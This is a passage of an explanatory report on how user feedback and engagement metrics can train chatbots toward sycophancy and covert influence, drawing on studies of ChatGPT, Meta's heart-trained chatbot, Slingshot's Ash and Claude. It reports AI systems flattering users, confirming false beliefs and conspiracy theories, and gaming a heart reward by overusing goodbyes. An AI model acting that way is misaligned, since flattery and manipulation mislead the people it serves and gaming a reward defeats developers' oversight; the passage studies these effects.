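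People who post about sycophancy are a poor sample of those who encounter it, because they noticed something and cared enough to write about it. The researchers also acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more technically minded than the general population. The study's percentages are rough, because the researchers counted themes by searching for keywords, including "letter" and "press", which must have brought in unrelated discussions. By this method, about 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy and about 10% were positive about it. Some users said that ChatGPT's reassurance had helped them through trauma or isolation.

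Users blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback in only about 0.05% of the discussions. Others blamed a business decision to keep people hooked, and one user suggested that everyone shapes ChatGPT through the way they talk to it. The low figure suggests that many people recognised the flattery without connecting it to their own feedback. It doesn't measure what raters know, because people can know about training without mentioning it and a word search misses many ways of describing it.

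How users responded to the compliments may matter more for training. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge the user. Other users skipped over the compliments, switched to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. The study doesn't list pressing thumbs-down among these responses. A user who learns to ignore compliments has noticed the influence and may dislike it, but her feedback doesn't penalize it.

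When a user who dislikes flattery leaves, the company sees a lost customer, but it also loses a critic from its pool of raters. Suppose 30 of 100 users dislike flattery and the other 70 enjoy it. If 20 of the critics leave, 70 of the remaining 80 users enjoy flattery, so the share who enjoy it rises from 70% to 88% without anyone changing their mind. The feedback the company collects will then favour flattery more.

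### What hearts taught Meta's chatbot

OpenAI believed that an extra reward based on user feedback had weakened its main reward. Han and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight given to users' heart reactions. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received in the live trial | Score for helpfulness | Replies containing "bye" |
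|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A separate reward model, trained on the judgments of paid annotators, produces the helpfulness score. That score fell as the weight on hearts rose, even though its own weight never changed, and the safety score fell in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues explain that a model can change only so much during training, so gains on one reward bring some losses on the others. This supports OpenAI's conjecture in principle, although it concerns a different company's model. These scores also conflict with the paper's claim that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", because the version that gained 28% lost 16% on helpfulness.

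The gains in hearts look smaller in absolute terms. Out of every 100,000 messages, users gave a heart to about 100 from the baseline version and 128 from the version trained most heavily on hearts. The middle version's gain could be anything from 0.7% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions but analysed each message as if it were independent, although one user can leave many hearts.

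Training on hearts made the chatbot's tone more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but barely changed the length of its replies. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question, because people tended to leave a heart as a conversation was closing. Rewarding long conversations would presumably have led to more replies ending with a question. Different kinds of user feedback can therefore select different behaviour, depending on when and why people give them.

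Users sometimes gave a heart to factual answers that seemed correct to them, but the reward model trained on hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counter this.

The influence that Han and colleagues found was overt, since a user can see a cheerful tone and repeated goodbyes. They looked for changes by reading replies and measuring positive sentiment with a program, and they acknowledge that these methods could miss subtler changes. Users decide which replies get a heart, so the researchers couldn't know in advance which changes to look for.

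### Training people to come back

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with return visits. When hearts made up ten percentage points more of a user's first-day reactions, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The researchers considered return visits too remote from any single reply to train on easily, but some developers now use them more directly.

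Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. *SAGE* (2026) describes how the company improves Ash's standing instructions by trial and error. In each cycle, the developers compare up to three clinician-reviewed sets with the current one. They first exclude any that do worse on tests for safety or sycophancy, then judge the rest mainly by how many users come back the next day.

This process selects the instructions that bring people back, without changing the model's parameters. The sycophancy test is a safeguard that OpenAI lacked in April 2025, but like the filters and flags described earlier, it can exclude only what it detects. The developers defend their choice of return visits on the grounds that the software logs them automatically, whereas symptom surveys are a burden and many users don't complete them. They also cite a finding that people who used Ash more improved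 more on a depression questionnaire. But people who are getting better may be more willing to keep using it, so this association doesn't establish that instructions that raise return visits also improve people's health.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for a conversational system optimised using signals from users' behaviour. Over three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group, the new version raised the share of people who came back after one, three, five and seven days by 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points. The total time people spent in conversation didn't change. This counts against the idea that training for return visits makes people chat for ever longer, but return rates can't show whether people came back because the system helped them or because they had come to depend on it.

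Engagement can also select a model without being part of its reward. The developers in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) test every update of their chat models on users and treat two measures of engagement as the main signs of success. "Breadth" reflects how regularly people use the product at all, and "depth" is the average amount of use among those who use it. If users who dislike flattery leave, and they had chatted less than average, depth rises even though nobody is chatting more. Breadth would fall, so a developer watching both could catch this.

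Outside chat, the time between feedback and retraining can be very short. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Its developers retrain it every day on whether people click, and in a ten-day test, daily retraining increased the click rate. A click doesn't show whether the shopper already wanted what was suggested or began to want it because of the suggestion.

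### Ratings from people who came to regret it, and from people who didn't

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how users of Anthropic's Claude rate conversations that may damage their judgment. They call a person *disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards, so they mostly assessed whether a conversation could disempower the user. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual conversations.

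In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential for false beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Claude most often encouraged false beliefs by validating what the user already thought, and the beliefs were most often about what was going on in another person's mind. The user's quarrel with her sister fits both descriptions.

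The ratings come from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table shows whether the share of thumbs-ups was above or below the average for all rated conversations.

| | False beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for harm | Above | Above | Above |
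| Signs that the harm had occurred | Above | Below | Below |

The upper row suggests that people don't notice the potential for harm or don't mind it. Anthropic stresses that these users played an active part, asking Claude whether they were in the wrong or telling it to write a message for them, and then accepting the answer with little resistance. The comparison can't show how they would have rated a more careful reply. But the pattern held across topics, so a tendency to rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones doesn't fully explain it.

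The lower row doesn't necessarily show that people mark a conversation down once they have acted on it and seen the result. That happened in the shopping experiment described earlier, where ratings fell when buyers learned what they had bought, but those shoppers each gave two ratings. Claude's users didn't rate the same conversation before and after acting on it. The researchers also identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and conversations full of regret will receive fewer thumbs-ups. People who sent a message that Claude had written and never regretted it would mostly be missing from that group.

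The exception for false beliefs is the most informative result on whether users can notice the influence they reward. Some users adopted elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and acted on them by ending relationships or confronting the supposed conspirators. Most expressed no regret and still believed the theories, and these conversations still had an above-average share of thumbs-ups. These users apparently didn't recognise the influence even after acting on it, and their feedback rewarded it. Asking them for ratings only after the consequences wouldn't have helped them.

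Whether such ratings change a model depends on what else the developer rewards. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose among them. Choosing from more replies changed the share of disempowering ones little. The raw ratings favoured disempowering conversations, but this reward model was roughly neutral, so it wouldn't have made the problem much worse or much better.

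The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, but the researchers can't identify the cause. Training on feedback could be responsible, although Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Alternatively, the mix of rated conversations may have changed. For example, if 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes, halving the complaints raises the disempowering share from 2% to 2.7%, even though the number of disempowering conversations is still 20.

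### Influence that never becomes an incident

All this evidence is biased towards influence that people can recognise. Anyone can see what is wrong with a screenshot of absurd praise. But a user whose chatbot left out her sister's side of a quarrel has nothing striking to post, and even if she suspected an omission, she would need a fuller reply to prove it.

The size of these products reduces the bias somewhat. In the earlier arithmetic, 5% of raters noticed covert influence. The same share of 100 million users would be five million people, more than enough to cause a scandal if they could show others what they had seen. A lack of incidents is therefore some evidence against influence that a small minority can recognise and demonstrate, but almost none against influence that appears only in averages, such as a chatbot that leaves each user slightly more convinced that they are in the right.

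Research on real conversations can miss influence in a similar way. In the Claude study, users who believed conspiracy theories didn't recognize them as such, but an outside reader could spot them at once, and so could the program that sorted the conversations. A conversation would count as ordinary if neither the user nor the program detected the influence in it. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their figures for actual harm as a lower bound.

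Outsiders can do little to fill the gap. According to Anthropic, they can use the companies' own analyses, which often cover questions the companies chose, or public collections of chats, which lean towards casual use. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's users. This let outsiders choose the questions, but records of conversations still can't show what a person would have thought after a different reply.

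Known incidents therefore can't show how often training selects covert influence compared with overt influence. If nine in ten known cases involved obvious flattery, that could be because flattery is more common or because covert influence mostly goes undetected.

Han and colleagues saw no gaming of the reward in the middle version of Meta's chatbot, although the share of its replies containing "bye" had nearly tripled, to one in fifty. A user would have had little chance of noticing such a small change. The researchers knew to count the word because the most heavily trained version had obviously overused it.
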